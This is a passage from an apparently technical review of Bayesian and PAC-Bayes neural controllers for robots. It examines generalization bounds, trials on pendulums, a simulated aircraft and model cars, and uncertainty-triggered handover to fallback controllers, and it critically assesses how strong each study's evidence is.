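Luo and colleagues apply the method to linear plants that vary from unit to unit, as products of one factory do, and their proof shows where the prior matters. Write $C(w)$ for the true average cost of one weight vector and $\hat C(w)$ for its average over the training sample. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[C(w)-\hat C(w)\big] \le \frac1\lambda\left\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda(C(w)-\hat C(w))}\right\}.$$

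The KL term is the only part of the right-hand side that depends on $Q$. The inequality therefore holds for all posteriors at once, so the designer may choose $Q$ after studying the data, even by minimising the bound. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes how the bound is used in robotics as a certificate and as a training objective.

The other term still depends on the sample through $\hat C$. By Markov's inequality, with probability $1-\delta$ it is at most $1/\delta$ times its average over fresh samples. The proof computes that average by swapping the order of averaging, so that $w$ is fixed while the sample varies. $\hat C(w)$ is then a mean of independent costs and seldom falls far below $C(w)$, so the term stays small. The swap is valid only if $P$ is the same for every sample. If $P$ could depend on the sample, a designer could train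 first, call the result the prior and report a KL of zero. In the worked example, this would reduce the added amount from 0.12 to 0.07, even for controllers that had only memorised the 1,000 environments.

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) notes that the prior can depend on data, as long as it is independent of the sample used for the empirical cost. A designer can therefore train the prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

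Luo and colleagues also do without the cap on costs, so they can keep the usual quadratic cost. In the one-state example, a normally distributed plant parameter gave every fixed gain an infinite expected cost. They avoid this by assuming known limits on the entries of the plant's matrices and by counting cost only up to a finite time, so that even an unstable loop has a finite average cost.

### Robots in new environments

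Majumdar and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. In the first, a simulated ground robot moves at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 cylinders, steering by a weighted sum of its distance readings. In the second, a simulated arm grasps objects from a depth image, using a neural network with Gaussian distributions over the weights of its last three layers. In the third, a real 75-gram drone flies for five seconds among large cylinders. All the guarantees hold with 99% confidence.

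| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed failure rate, at most | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, 50 candidate controllers | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Ground robot, 50 candidate controllers | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Ground robot, 50 candidate controllers | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Ground robot, Gaussian over 10 gains | 100 | 22.4% | 7.5% |
| Grasping, neural network | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% |
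| Drone, 100 candidate controllers | 1,000 (simulated) | 11.4% | 2 of 20 flights |

Training on more environments tightens the guarantee but barely changes how well the ground robot drives. With only 50 candidate controllers, the risk of overfitting is small, and a hundred environments are enough to find good controllers.

The drone result is weaker evidence than it looks. A drone that succeeded on only 75% of flights would still succeed on at least 18 out of 20 about one time in eleven. The drone in the experiment also carried no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the cylinders and a computer calculated the readings a sensor would have given. And the guarantee covers the simulated environments, so it applies to the real netted hall only as far as the simulation is accurate.

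Grasping is the only task on which Majumdar and colleagues compare their policy with an ordinary network. A deterministic network with the same architecture, trained only to minimise the training cost, succeeded on about 78% of 1,000 new objects, against 82% for the PAC-Bayes policy. They attribute the difference to overfitting. The gap is about twice what chance would typically produce with that many objects, although another training run might shift either number. The PAC-Bayes policy had both a KL penalty in training and random weights in use, and they don't report a trial of the mean-weight controller, which would have separated these effects. The arm also makes a single decision per object and then closes its gripper without further feedback, so the trial doesn't show what random weights do in a closed loop.

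Majumdar and colleagues add that minimising the training cost alone gives no guarantee for new objects. Testing the trained network on fresh objects does give one. Based on the deterministic network's results on 1,000 test objects, a standard Chernoff bound guarantees a success rate of about 74%, compared with 70.6% for the PAC-Bayes policy at the same confidence. However, PAC-Bayes needs no objects beyond the training set. Majumdar and colleagues name deterministic policies as a goal for future work, because safety-critical applications may call for them.

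### Stable networks from an optimal posterior

Some of the controllers in a posterior may be unstable, and a bound on average cost doesn't exclude them. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* removes them through the design of the network. The method requires a known model $f$ of the plant, and the plant must be stable already or have a simple controller that makes it so. At each step the network's input is the difference between the measured state and the state that the model predicted,

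$$\hat w_t = x_t - f_t(x_{t-1:0},\,u_{t-1:0}), \qquad u_t = \mathcal{M}^\theta_t(\hat w_{t:0}),$$

where $x_{t-1:0}$ and $u_{t-1:0}$ are all earlier states and actions and $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the model is exact, $\hat w_t$ is precisely the outside disturbance, whatever the controller has done so far. The controller's own actions then never come back to it as input. Disturbances pass through the network $\mathcal{M}^\theta$ and then through the plant, and a chain of two stable systems is stable. The team uses two kinds of recurrent network that are stable for every value of $\theta$, so every draw from every distribution over $\theta$ stabilises the plant.

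A single network with arbitrary weights would have the same guarantee. The guarantee depends on the exact model and covers only disturbances with finite total energy, such as one push, not noise that never stops. It also doesn't rule out collisions.

The data in this setting are recorded disturbances, and Bayes' theorem is no help in learning from them. The wind does not depend on which controller is steering, so every controller gives the recorded gusts the same likelihood, and the Bayesian posterior would equal the prior. The team uses a Gibbs distribution instead,

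$$Q^*(\theta) \propto P(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda \hat C(\theta)},$$

which minimises the expected value of their bound. With costs limited to 1, they set $\lambda=\sqrt{8S\ln(1/\delta)}$ for $S$ recorded disturbances. For $S=32$ and $\delta=0.1$ this is about 24, so a rise of 0.1 in a controller's training cost cuts its probability to about a eleventh. If $\lambda\hat C$ were a negative log-likelihood, the formula would be Bayes' theorem again.

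PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any posterior, as Majumdar and colleagues stress, and the prior need not be true in a Bayesian sense. The bound could therefore also cover a BNN trained to imitate a teacher. A designer would run controllers drawn from the BNN's posterior in $N$ environments and put their average cost into the bound, though imitation training does not directly reduce that cost.

Like a Bayesian posterior, $Q^*$ has to be approximated, and the team tries two methods. Stein variational gradient descent draws several weight vectors, called particles, from the prior. It then moves them towards high posterior probability while pushing them apart, and the designer picks one of them at random. Normalizing flows learn a chain of invertible functions that turns Gaussian samples into samples from an approximation of $Q^*$.

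In the main experiment, two simulated robots pass through a narrow gap without touching each other or the walls. Only the robots' starting positions vary. The team trained the controllers on 32 examples, tested them on 500 new ones, and repeated both steps with five random seeds. The table gives results for the two network types, recurrent equilibrium networks first and state-space models second.

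| Training method | Collisions on new examples | Average cost on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise training cost only | 5.27% / 4.64% | 0.092 / 0.090 |
| Gibbs posterior, one particle | 0.90% / 0.91% | 0.088 / 0.088 |
| Gibbs posterior, five particles | 0.69% / 0.65% | 0.073 / 0.073 |
| Gibbs posterior, normalizing flow | 0.72% / 0.75% | 0.074 / 0.076 |

The one-particle row is the best evidence of where the benefit comes from. A single particle has no others to repel it, so it climbs to a peak of the posterior and stops there. This produces an ordinary fixed network trained with a penalty on large weights, a common remedy for overfitting. That penalty alone accounts for more than nine-tenths of the reduction in collisions. The 5.27% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.16 points, but the 4.64% for the state-space model is much more precise and supports the same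 interpretation.

Average cost falls mainly with five particles or a flow. The drop might reflect a benefit from the distribution itself, but it is hard to interpret because those controllers had 14% to 18% lower cost on new examples than on their training examples. Controllers usually do worse on new examples, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal.

The bounds held for all the controllers the team sampled, but they are loose. For $S=32$ and $\delta=0.1$, the two constant terms alone put the basic bound 0.19 above the lowest achievable training cost, while the measured costs were below 0.1. The bound exceeded 1 for up to 128 examples when the team computed it directly from the original prior. Training the prior on part of the data brought the bound below 1 with as few as four examples. The team also tuned the width of the prior on a quarter of the recorded data, and a strictly valid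 bound would have to leave that quarter out.

### What an average can hide

A certified average collision rate of 17% is consistent with a posterior in which every sampled controller collides in 17% of environments, and also with one in which 17% of sampled controllers always collide and the rest never do. The difference matters to a manufacturer that draws one weight vector and installs it in every car, because in the second case there is a 17% chance that every car will collide in every environment.

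The 2025 paper narrows this gap with a bound for the single controller that the designer draws. Its $\delta$ then covers an unlucky draw as well as unlucky data, so at $\delta=0.1$ up to one attempt in ten may produce a controller that violates the bound. The team suggests drawing ten controllers, dividing $\delta$ by ten and keeping the one that looks best when they resample the training data. In their test, the chosen controller had a cost 8% lower than the average draw and 20% lower than the worst. The distribution supplies the candidates, but the controller that runs is one fixed network.

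Both bounds still average over environments, so using them to rule out rare failures takes a very large number of environments. Suppose the KL is 20, $\delta$ is 0.01 and no draw collides in training. Even with the tighter formula, certifying at most one collision in a million runs takes about 34 million environments. Guaranteeing that no draw can ever reach an unsafe state requires a different kind of proof, one that restricts the weights.

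### When the environments change

Both bounds assume that future environments come from the same distribution as the training sample. Majumdar and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by enlarging the cylinders by 0.11 m on average. The ordinary bound, computed from 5,000 environments with the smaller cylinders, gave a collision rate of at most 7.0%, but even a policy trained on the larger cylinders collided with them in about 7.9% of runs. A version of the bound that allows for a limited change in the distribution gave a rate of at most 19.7% from the original environments. The policy trained with it collided in 8.2% of runs with the larger cylinders, so this bound held but was loose. The allowance adds the same constant to the bound for every controller.

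Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, allow for a change in the disturbance distribution by adding a term to the bound that depends on the controller. The term is the size of the permitted change multiplied by the controller's sensitivity, which is the most its cost can rise per unit of extra disturbance. Training therefore favours less sensitive controllers. They tested the method on a two-state linear plant over ten steps, with a shift in the average disturbance chosen to do harm. The ordinary bound failed at every sample size they tried, while the adjusted bound held, and controllers trained with the adjusted bound also had lower costs under the shift. The designer has to decide in advance how large a change to allow for, and a training sample from the old distribution provides no information about how large the change will be.

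## Trials that compare Bayesian and ordinary neural controllers

The most direct way to test uncertain weights is to subject a Bayesian controller and an ordinary neural network to the same disturbance and compare their performance. Researchers have run such tests on pendulums and on a simulated aircraft. One team has also tested a Bayesian car controller on unfamiliar tracks, but without an ordinary network for comparison. The results of the comparisons depend a good deal on how the ordinary network was trained.

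### Controlling a pendulum through its energy

A group at Boise State University compared Bayesian and ordinary neural controllers within passivity-based control, which works by changing a machine's energy. Sirichotiyakul (2022), in *Data-Driven Passivity-Based Control of Underactuated Robotic Systems*, describes the method as using a suitable control input to turn the real system into a fictitious one with better stability.

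Take a frictionless pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Let $\alpha$ be its angle from upright, $J$ its moment of inertia, $\tau$ the torque that gravity exerts when it is horizontal, and $u$ the motor's torque. Then

$$J\ddot\alpha = \tau\sin\alpha + u, \qquad E = \tfrac12 J\dot\alpha^2 + \tau\cos\alpha, \qquad \dot E = u\,\dot\alpha.$$

Only the motor can add to the energy $E$, and this property makes the system passive. The pendulum falls away from upright because its potential energy is highest there. The controller $u = -\kappa\sin\alpha - c\,\dot\alpha$ reverses this. With it, the pendulum moves as if its energy were

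$$E_d = \tfrac12 J\dot\alpha^2 + (\kappa-\tau)(1-\cos\alpha), \qquad \dot E_d = -c\,\dot\alpha^2.$$

If the stiffness $\kappa$ exceeds $\tau$, this new energy is lowest when the pendulum is upright, and the damping term reduces it until the pendulum comes to rest there, from almost any starting state. Engineers call $E_d$ a storage function. According to *Global Stabilisation of Underactuated Mechanical Systems via PID Passivity-Based Control* (2016), energy shaping plus damping injection was still the basis of most work in the field 34 years after its introduction.

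The condition $\kappa>\tau$ also shows how much error in the plant model the controller tolerates. If a designer expects $\tau=1$ newton metre and chooses $\kappa=1.2$, the controller can hold up any pendulum whose gravity torque is less than 20% above the expected value.

The method is harder to apply to underactuated machines, which have more degrees of freedom than control inputs. In an inertia wheel pendulum, for example, a motor spins a wheel at the end of the pendulum and the reaction swings the pendulum, so one motor must control two moving parts. *Symplectic ODE-Net* (2019) notes that shaping the potential energy alone can't bring such a machine to a chosen position, so the controller must shape the kinetic energy too. Finding a storage function then means solving nonlinear partial differential equations, which Sirichotiyakul considers difficult for systems with many degrees of freedom.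 The Boise State group trains a neural network to supply the function and computes the control action from its gradients.

### The pendulum trials

Sirichotiyakul and colleagues first tested their neural method on a cart-pole, a pole hinged to a moving cart, in simulation and on real hardware. The controller had to swing the pole up from hanging. To address errors in the system model and measurement noise, they then put a probability distribution on the controller's parameters. They demonstrated this version on a simple pendulum.

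The same three researchers, Ashenafi, Sirichotiyakul and Satici, made a fuller comparison on the inertia wheel pendulum in *Robust Passivity-Based Control of Underactuated Systems via Neural Approximators and Bayesian Inference* (2022). They trained one controller with point estimates of its weights and another with a posterior found by variational inference, then ran both on the swing-up task in simulation and on hardware. They present the Bayesian version as more robust to parameter errors and measurement noise, though their abstract doesn't say how large the improvement is. The hardware runs strengthen the evidence, since a real machine has friction and delays that a simulation may lack.

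They describe the network's weights as samples from the posterior, which could mean one draw per run or a new draw at every step. The difference matters for passivity because each weight vector defines its own storage function. A controller that keeps one vector can steadily decrease that function, whereas one that redraws keeps changing the function it is decreasing. In the pendulum example without damping, suppose that $\kappa-\tau$ is 2 whenever the pendulum moves towards upright and 1 whenever it moves away. With either value held constant, the pendulum would keep swinging about upright by the same small amount, but with this alternation the swing grows by about 41% each time the pendulum crosses the top. Independent random draws would rarely follow this pattern, and damping would help, but the simple energy argument for stability no longer applies when the weights are redrawn.

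The group's ordinary networks were already fairly robust. Sirichotiyakul and Satici (2021), in *Combining Energy-Shaping Control of Dynamical Systems with Data-Driven Approaches*, reported that a version without weight distributions was robust in simulation and on hardware. Sirichotiyakul and Satici (2023), in *Data-Driven Passivity-Based Control of Underactuated Mechanical Systems via Interconnection and Damping Assignment*, attributed the stability of a later design, for the inertia wheel pendulum and a ball on a beam, to the passivity structure, which their neural network preserves. The Bayesian version therefore has to be shown to add robustness beyond what this structure provides.

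Others have started to build on that extra margin. *Robust Control of Contact-Rich Robots via Neural Bayesian Inference* (Ashenafi, 2023) combines Bayesian learning with passivity-based control for robots whose equations of motion change whenever they touch something. A poor model of the contact forces can make these robots unstable. The Poonawala Lab at the University of Kentucky plans to train controllers the same way in a joint project with Satici's group, because it expects the technique to handle unknown parameters well.

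### What a fair baseline needs

In their one-state analysis, Ashenafi and colleagues account for errors in the plant and the measurements only in the Bayesian method. The Bayesian controller therefore differs from the ordinary one both in having a distribution over its weights and in having a design that takes account of plants other than the expected one. If a pendulum trial follows the same plan and the Bayesian controller wins, readers cannot tell which difference was responsible.

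The pendulum formula makes it easy to separate the effect of training on varied pendulums from the effect of a weight distribution. As an invented example, suppose that training on the expected pendulum alone gives a stiffness of 1.2, and that training on pendulums with up to 50% more gravity torque gives 1.6. Suppose also that adding a weight distribution leaves the mean stiffness unchanged but gives it a standard deviation of 0.1. The test pendulum has 30% more gravity torque than expected, so it needs a stiffness above 1.3.

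| Controller | Trained on the expected pendulum only | Trained on varied pendulums |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stiffness | 1.2, always falls | 1.6, always stays up |
| Stiffness drawn once per run | Mean 1.2, stays up in 16% of runs | Mean 1.6, stays up in 99.9% of runs |

In a trial that compares only the top-left and bottom-right cells, the pendulum always falls under the ordinary controller and almost never under the Bayesian one. This doesn't show that uncertain weights are responsible, because the fixed controller trained on varied pendulums does slightly better than the Bayesian one. The distribution helps a little in the left-hand column, because some draws happen to be stiff enough. Averaging the actions of many draws would bring the stiffness back to 1.2, and the pendulum would fall every time.

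Real training might change the mean stiffness. The motion depends on the difference $\kappa-\tau$, so a controller whose stiffness varies during training produces the same range of motions as a fixed controller on pendulums whose gravity torque varies. Training with random weights can therefore have the same effect as training on varied pendulums, and may raise the mean stiffness even if the simulator contains only one. This would be a benefit of Bayesian training, and the mean-weight controller would keep it without acting at random. It requires closed-loop training, because random weights don't add new states to a fixed set of recordings. Comparison with an ordinary network trained with random disturbances added to its actions would show whether the randomness needs to be in the weights.

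A baseline trained on one plant can also fail because the model of that plant is bad. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on controllers for a pendulum on a cart, designed in simulation and then tried on a physical rig. Controllers designed with an accurate model withstood disturbances and small mismatches, while those designed with a poor model did well in simulation but failed on the rig. If a Bayesian controller beats a baseline designed with a poor model, its advantage might disappear once the baseline is redesigned using accurate measurements of the cart.

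Domain randomization already varies the plant during training without putting distributions on the weights. For *RAIWAY* (2026), a two-legged robot on wheels, the training simulator shrinks the wheel radius by up to 4 cm, shifts the wheel's centre by up to 2 cm either way, changes the wheel's mass by between −50 and +200 g, and makes the wheels slip at random. The team also fine-tunes the control policy on the imperfect estimates of ground contact that it will receive in operation. Tests of whether a Bayesian controller is robust to parameter errors and sensor noise should compare it with a fixed network trained this way, on the same plants and with the same amount of simulation.

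The KL term in variational training could also explain the Bayesian controllers' advantage, because it acts as a penalty on the weights. In the trial with two robots and a narrow gap, a similar penalty on a network with fixed weights produced most of the reduction in collisions, so a baseline without a penalty may do worse because it overfits.

### A Bayesian network inside an adaptive controller

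An adaptive controller keeps learning while it operates, so both versions can learn from the same plant during the trial. Joshi and Chowdhary (2021), in *Stochastic Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control*, made such a comparison. In model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how the plant should respond, and the controller adjusts itself until the plant follows that reference. Their plant is

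$$\dot x = Ax + B\big(u+\Delta(x)\big), \qquad u = u_{\text{linear}} - W^\top\Phi(x),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are known and $\Delta(x)$ is an unknown disturbance. A conventional linear controller does the basic steering. The neural network estimates the disturbance, and the controller subtracts the estimate. If the estimate were perfect, the plant would follow the reference exactly.

The network's inner layers turn the state into a list of features $\Phi(x)$, and its last layer combines these using the weights $W$. The last layer adapts continuously to the tracking error, by a rule with a stability proof. The inner layers learn more slowly from stored examples, with the network's own current estimates as targets because no sensor measures $\Delta$ directly. The earlier, deterministic design keeps the inner weights fixed between updates, while the stochastic version gives them a distribution,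 trained with Bayes by Backprop. In the stability analysis, the control action uses random draws of the features at every instant, and the last layer learns from an average over many draws.

The test was a simulation of wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation of aircraft with slender wings. With roll angle $\phi$ and roll rate $p$, the disturbance was

$$\Delta = 1 + 0.2314\,\phi + 0.6918\,p - 0.6245\,|\phi|p + 0.1\,|p|p + 0.214\,\phi^3.$$

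Both controllers had to follow step commands, using a reference model with a natural frequency of 2 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.5. Joshi and Chowdhary made the task harder with a large constant disturbance, steps of different sizes and a high learning rate. The deterministic controller oscillated more than the Bayesian one, its disturbance estimates were noisier and its last-layer weights settled less well.

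The advantage appears in time plots, without error totals or repeated runs, so its size and consistency are uncertain. The linear part of the controller alone would keep the aircraft stable near level flight. But based on the published gains and coefficients, the aircraft would settle at about 15 degrees of unwanted roll if the equation's angles are in radians. The trial therefore mostly measures how smoothly each network removes an error, and doesn't test whether random weights can stabilize an otherwise unstable loop.

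Neither controller trained on varied aircraft, so this comparison avoids one problem with the pendulum baseline. However, both used the same high learning rate, and a lower one might have made the deterministic version less noisy. Joshi and Chowdhary attribute the less noisy estimates to the regularizing effect of the prior, but they did not test a deterministic network with a weight penalty, which could have the same effect.

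### Do random weights help the controller learn?

Joshi and Chowdhary also argue that randomness itself helps, through what they call induced persistency of excitation. Excitation is persistent when the features vary enough, over every interval of a given length, to identify the last layer's weights. Suppose the aircraft holds a constant roll angle, so that two features both stay at 1, and the true disturbance is 4. The last layer can cancel it with the weights (3, 1), (2, 2) or any other pair that adds up to 4. Data from this flight cannot determine which pair will work when the aircraft rolls. If the features keep varying in different ways, only one pair fits all the data.

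A Bayesian network's features vary even when the aircraft doesn't move, because the inner weights are random. Joshi and Chowdhary prove that the features have positive variance and conclude that the last layer's weights converge to a neighbourhood of their ideal values.

The problem is that the true disturbance doesn't respond to the draws. If each feature in the example has independent noise with variance $s^2$, and the last layer learns from those noisy features, it minimises on average

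$$(4-w_1-w_2)^2 + s^2(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

With $s^2=0.5$, the noise makes the weights settle at (1.6, 1.6) wherever they start. These weights cancel only 3.2 of the disturbance of 4, and they are wrong if the ideal pair was (3, 1). The random features act as a penalty on large weights, which could well make the weights look calmer in a plot. Joshi and Chowdhary's error equation contains the same effect, since its random term multiplies the current weights. In the next step of the proof, that term instead multiplies the difference between the current and ideal weights, so the weights appear to be pulled towards the ideal. Their rule for updating the last layer also averages over draws, so the penalty fades as the number of draws grows.

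Random weights can excite the system by moving the ailerons, so that the aircraft rolls slightly and the flight data become more informative. Random feedback gains similarly help to identify an unknown linear plant during a trial period. But an engineer can also add a small test signal to an ordinary controller and choose its size and timing. Joshi and Chowdhary mention injecting outside perturbations into the learning process as a straightforward remedy, though they don't compare it with random weights.

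Their stability theorem puts a price on the randomness. It guarantees that the tracking error eventually stays, in a mean-square sense, within a band of size

$$\frac{c_\epsilon+\sqrt{c_\epsilon^2+2\lambda c_G}}{\lambda},$$

where $c_\epsilon$ reflects the network's approximation error, $c_G$ grows with the variance of the random features, and $\lambda$ reflects how strongly the reference system corrects errors. With $\lambda=1$ and $c_\epsilon=0.1$, the band is 0.2 without randomness and 0.4 with $c_G=0.04$. Random features therefore weaken the guarantee unless they also make the network a better approximator.

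### A car on unfamiliar tracks

Kumari and colleagues tested whether a BNN trained on recordings from one track, Forza, could steer on another. The network drove a full lap of E-Track 4, a similar track 7.041 km long and 15 m wide, at a target speed of 60 miles per hour, without leaving the road or needing help. They describe averaging the predictions of many weight draws and report a mean and a standard deviation for the steering, which suggests that the car used the averaged action. They changed only the track and didn't add sensor noise or alter the car.

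On twistier tracks, a person took over when the spread of the sampled steering angles, divided by their mean, stayed outside ±3 for 50 steps of two milliseconds. This happened at one hairpin on the Wheel 2 track and at several on Summer. The ratio is an odd measure for steering because the mean angle on a straight is close to zero, so the ratio can be huge even when the samples nearly agree. In a hairpin, the large mean angle makes it smaller. Because a person took over at those hairpins, the laps also can't show how the BNN would have steered through them by itself.

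Kumari and colleagues list better generalization from limited data among their contributions, but they leave comparison with earlier work to future research. They describe a six-layer ordinary network but give no driving results for it. The nearest comparison is in *Vehicle lateral control using Machine Learning for automated vehicle guidance* (2023), where a vehicle steered by an ordinary network crashed before completing 10% of a new track. That study proposed replacing the network with a BNN, which it already described as generalizing better.

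Together, the two studies seem to favour the BNN. But the 2023 study also tested a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and the forest finished the new track without crashing. A trained random forest has no neural weights and no randomness while it drives, so its success suggests that averaging many imperfect predictors may be enough, without uncertain weights. An ensemble of ordinary networks, each trained from different initial weights on the same Forza recordings, would test this directly.

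The choice of training roads also matters. *NeuroDOB* (2025), a study of an ordinary neural steering controller, treats the diversity of training roads as something to investigate. Its simulated car drives at 50 km/h, and its training data come from two roads, one of which differs only slightly in shape and curvature from the road used to test generalization. Comparing a BNN trained on one track with an ordinary network trained on several would favor the ordinary network, the reverse of the pendulum problem. To isolate the effect of the weight distribution, both networks would need to be trained on the same recordings, first from one track and then from several, and tested over enough laps on new tracks to distinguish reliable driving from luck.

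## Trials in which uncertainty decides which controller acts

In Kumari and colleagues' trial, a person took over when the BNN's sampled steering angles spread too far apart. Several teams have automated this handover. In their schemes, a BNN usually steers with the average of its samples and hands over control when the spread is too large. Because these schemes use the random weights to measure uncertainty, the trials have to show that the spread rises before the controller makes a dangerous mistake.

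### Three networks on a model car

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known trial on their one-fifth-scale model car with its three BNNs. First, a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of driving and carries out the first action, drove 100 laps of an oval track in one direction at a target speed of 5 metres per second. The three networks learned to imitate its steering. One takes seven numbers from GPS as input, including position, heading and speed. The other two have about 30 million parameters each and take images from the left and right cameras.

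Twenty times a second, each network processes its input ten times, dropping different weights at random each time. Its command is the mean of the ten resulting steering angles. The car follows the command from the network with the lowest total variance, which is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric variance.

The aleatoric part, which the network itself predicts, comes from the training loss,

$$\mathcal L = \frac{(u^*-\hat u)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\hat\sigma^2,$$

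where $u^*$ is the expert's steering angle. A large $\hat\sigma^2$ makes errors cheaper, but the logarithm charges for it. For inputs where the squared error is typically $e^2$, the loss is lowest at $\hat\sigma^2=e^2$, so the network learns the usual size of its own errors. It can learn this only for inputs like those in the recordings.

Lee and colleagues also considered a weighted average of the three networks' commands, giving less weight to those with higher variance. They rejected it because a left turn from one network and a right turn from another can average to a command that causes a collision, as in Michelmore and colleagues' obstacle example. Picking one network avoids averaging across networks, but the next step could pick a network that turns the other way, and each network's own command is still an average of ten draws. The trial doesn't test the argument for picking one network,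 since Lee and colleagues report neither an obstacle on the oval nor a run with weighted averaging.

Faulty sensors are another reason to select one network instead of averaging all three. Suppose the networks normally have equal variances and a fault doubles the variance of one. In a weighted average, the faulty network would keep a fifth of the weight, so an error of 10 degrees would shift the car's steering by 2 degrees. With selection, that network would have no effect on the steering, provided the variance estimates are accurate.

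Without added noise, each network could drive alone until the car's batteries ran out. Lee and colleagues then corrupted the sensor data after four normal laps by moving the GPS position to points outside the track and drawing rows of grey bars across the camera images. Each network, driving alone, crashed soon after the noise began in all ten of its runs. With the three networks together, the car completed three runs of 17 laps each without a crash. The table shows how often the car followed each network.

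| Sensors with added noise | GPS network | Left-camera network | Right-camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

The GPS results fit the explanation that the variance reveals a fault. Under noise, the GPS network's variance rose by orders of magnitude and its share of the steering fell from 73.4% to 22.7%. Some use of that network is harmless, because the noise was frequent but not constant. If the car never followed the GPS network on a corrupted reading and used it as often as usual on clean ones, a 22.7% share would mean that noise affected 69% of steps.

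The figures for the left camera are less convincing. Noise only doubled that network's variance, and the share of steps on which it controlled the car fell from 13.9% to 10.0%. By the same calculation, if the switch never chose the left camera when its image was corrupted, noise occurred on only 28% of steps. If noise was instead as frequent as on the GPS, the car followed the left camera on about 8% of the steps with a corrupted image. Lee and colleagues don't state how often the noise occurred, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

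Ten draws are also too few to detect a doubling reliably. Suppose two networks have purely epistemic, normally distributed uncertainty, and one has twice the variance of the other. With ten draws from each, the more uncertain network will appear more certain about one time in six. A hundredfold increase, like the one in the GPS network, is practically impossible to miss.

The camera tests were a weak test of the switch, because the GPS network was already doing nearly three-quarters of the steering and could have driven those laps alone. The car had to abandon its usual controller only under GPS noise, which lasted for two laps in each run. Three successful runs are a clear improvement on ten crashes out of ten, but a controller that crashed in 63% of runs would still complete three in a row one time in twenty.

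Lee and colleagues compared their switching rule with single networks but not with other rules, such as taking the median of the three steering commands. If one sensor fails, the median always lies within the range of the two healthy commands, and computing it requires no variances. The median could fail when both cameras are corrupt, so a comparison in that test might have favoured the Bayesian rule. For the GPS, checking whether the reported position lies on the track would have caught the noise they added. They prefer BNNs to conventional fault detection because the conventional approach requires knowing what a normal reading looks like. That is a fair objection for camera images but a weaker one for a position on a known oval. Without these comparisons, the trial is stronger evidence for using separate sensors than for using weight distributions.

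### Handing control to a fallback

A car with a single BNN can use the network's variance to decide when to switch to a different kind of controller. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (*Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, 2018) trained a dropout network to imitate a model predictive controller, then returned control to that controller whenever the network's uncertainty crossed a threshold. They don't use the model predictive controller all the time because it may need too much power or computation for a long mission.

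Earlier work had set the threshold by hand, but the researchers used reinforcement learning. Their program draws candidate thresholds from a normal distribution, runs the controller with each, refits the distribution to the candidates that earn the most reward, and repeats. The reward is one point for every step on which the network steers, plus $T$ points for completing a run of up to $T$ steps. Rewarding success alone would favour a threshold of zero, which would leave the expert always in charge.

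This reward favors late handovers. Letting the network steer for one more step earns a point and a crash loses $T$ points, so the delay raises the expected reward whenever it adds less than $1/T$ to the chance of crashing. For a run of 200 steps, this threshold is half a percentage point per step. A designer who cares more about safety would have to raise the reward for completing the run.

They tested the scheme on two simulated tasks. In the first, the network had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart whose mass suddenly dropped to between a tenth and three-tenths of its original value. For a version that saw only camera images, the disturbance was instead a new object in the picture. In the second task, a car drove round a track at 5 metres per second until an obstacle appeared that was absent from the training images. The uncertainty rose in each case, and the program found thresholds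 that gave the expert time to recover. They plot success and failure against the threshold but do not report an overall detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

The network had never encountered these disturbances, but the threshold had been fitted to them. A real car would meet obstacles that were not used to set its threshold. Uncertainty also grew with the size of a new object, and in tests with colour images it was so sensitive to the object's colour that the team switched to greyscale. The system may therefore miss a small, dull obstacle and raise an alarm over a harmless, bright one. In the driving task, the team found that uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal".

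A controller can also respond to high uncertainty by asking for more training data. In *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, a robot faces a series of contexts, such as bodies with different masses and limb lengths. The network's input doesn't identify the context, but it includes the last few states, actions and rewards, from which the network can infer it. At each step the robot applies the mean of the sampled actions and averages their standard deviation over recent steps. If this average exceeds $c\,\Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the average uncertainty in the contexts already learned and $c$ is a factor the designer chooses, the robot stops and requests a demonstration.

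The team checked the link between uncertainty and performance on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to swing up a pole at its end. They trained the BNN with one weight attached to the pole, then tested it with other weights, running each five times. Runs with higher uncertainty earned less reward. But the team totalled the uncertainty over each whole run, and a pendulum that is already failing passes through states the demonstrator never visited. The uncertainty may therefore have risen because the run was going wrong, which would make it a poor early warning. Analysing only the first second or so of each run would show whether uncertainty rises before the run goes wrong.

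In simulations of two walking and swimming robots, the selective learner performed almost as well as one that requested a demonstration in every context, but made fewer requests. The team plots the reduction in requests but doesn't give a percentage. A late alarm does little harm in this use, because the robot can restart the task after the demonstration. The team suggests that an alarm could instead trigger a back-up controller or a controlled stop, but didn't test either.

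In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty as the disagreement within a small group of separately trained networks, and requested demonstrations where it was highest. On three real tasks, this raised the final average success rate from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations.

*PROOF* (2026) describes a legged robot that estimates the terrain from depth images and reverts to walking without vision when the estimate's variance is high. The robot is explicitly trained to walk without vision so that this fallback works in the conditions that trigger it. A single network outputs the variance and is trained much like the aleatoric term in the model car, so the method doesn't need a distribution over weights.

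### Confident errors

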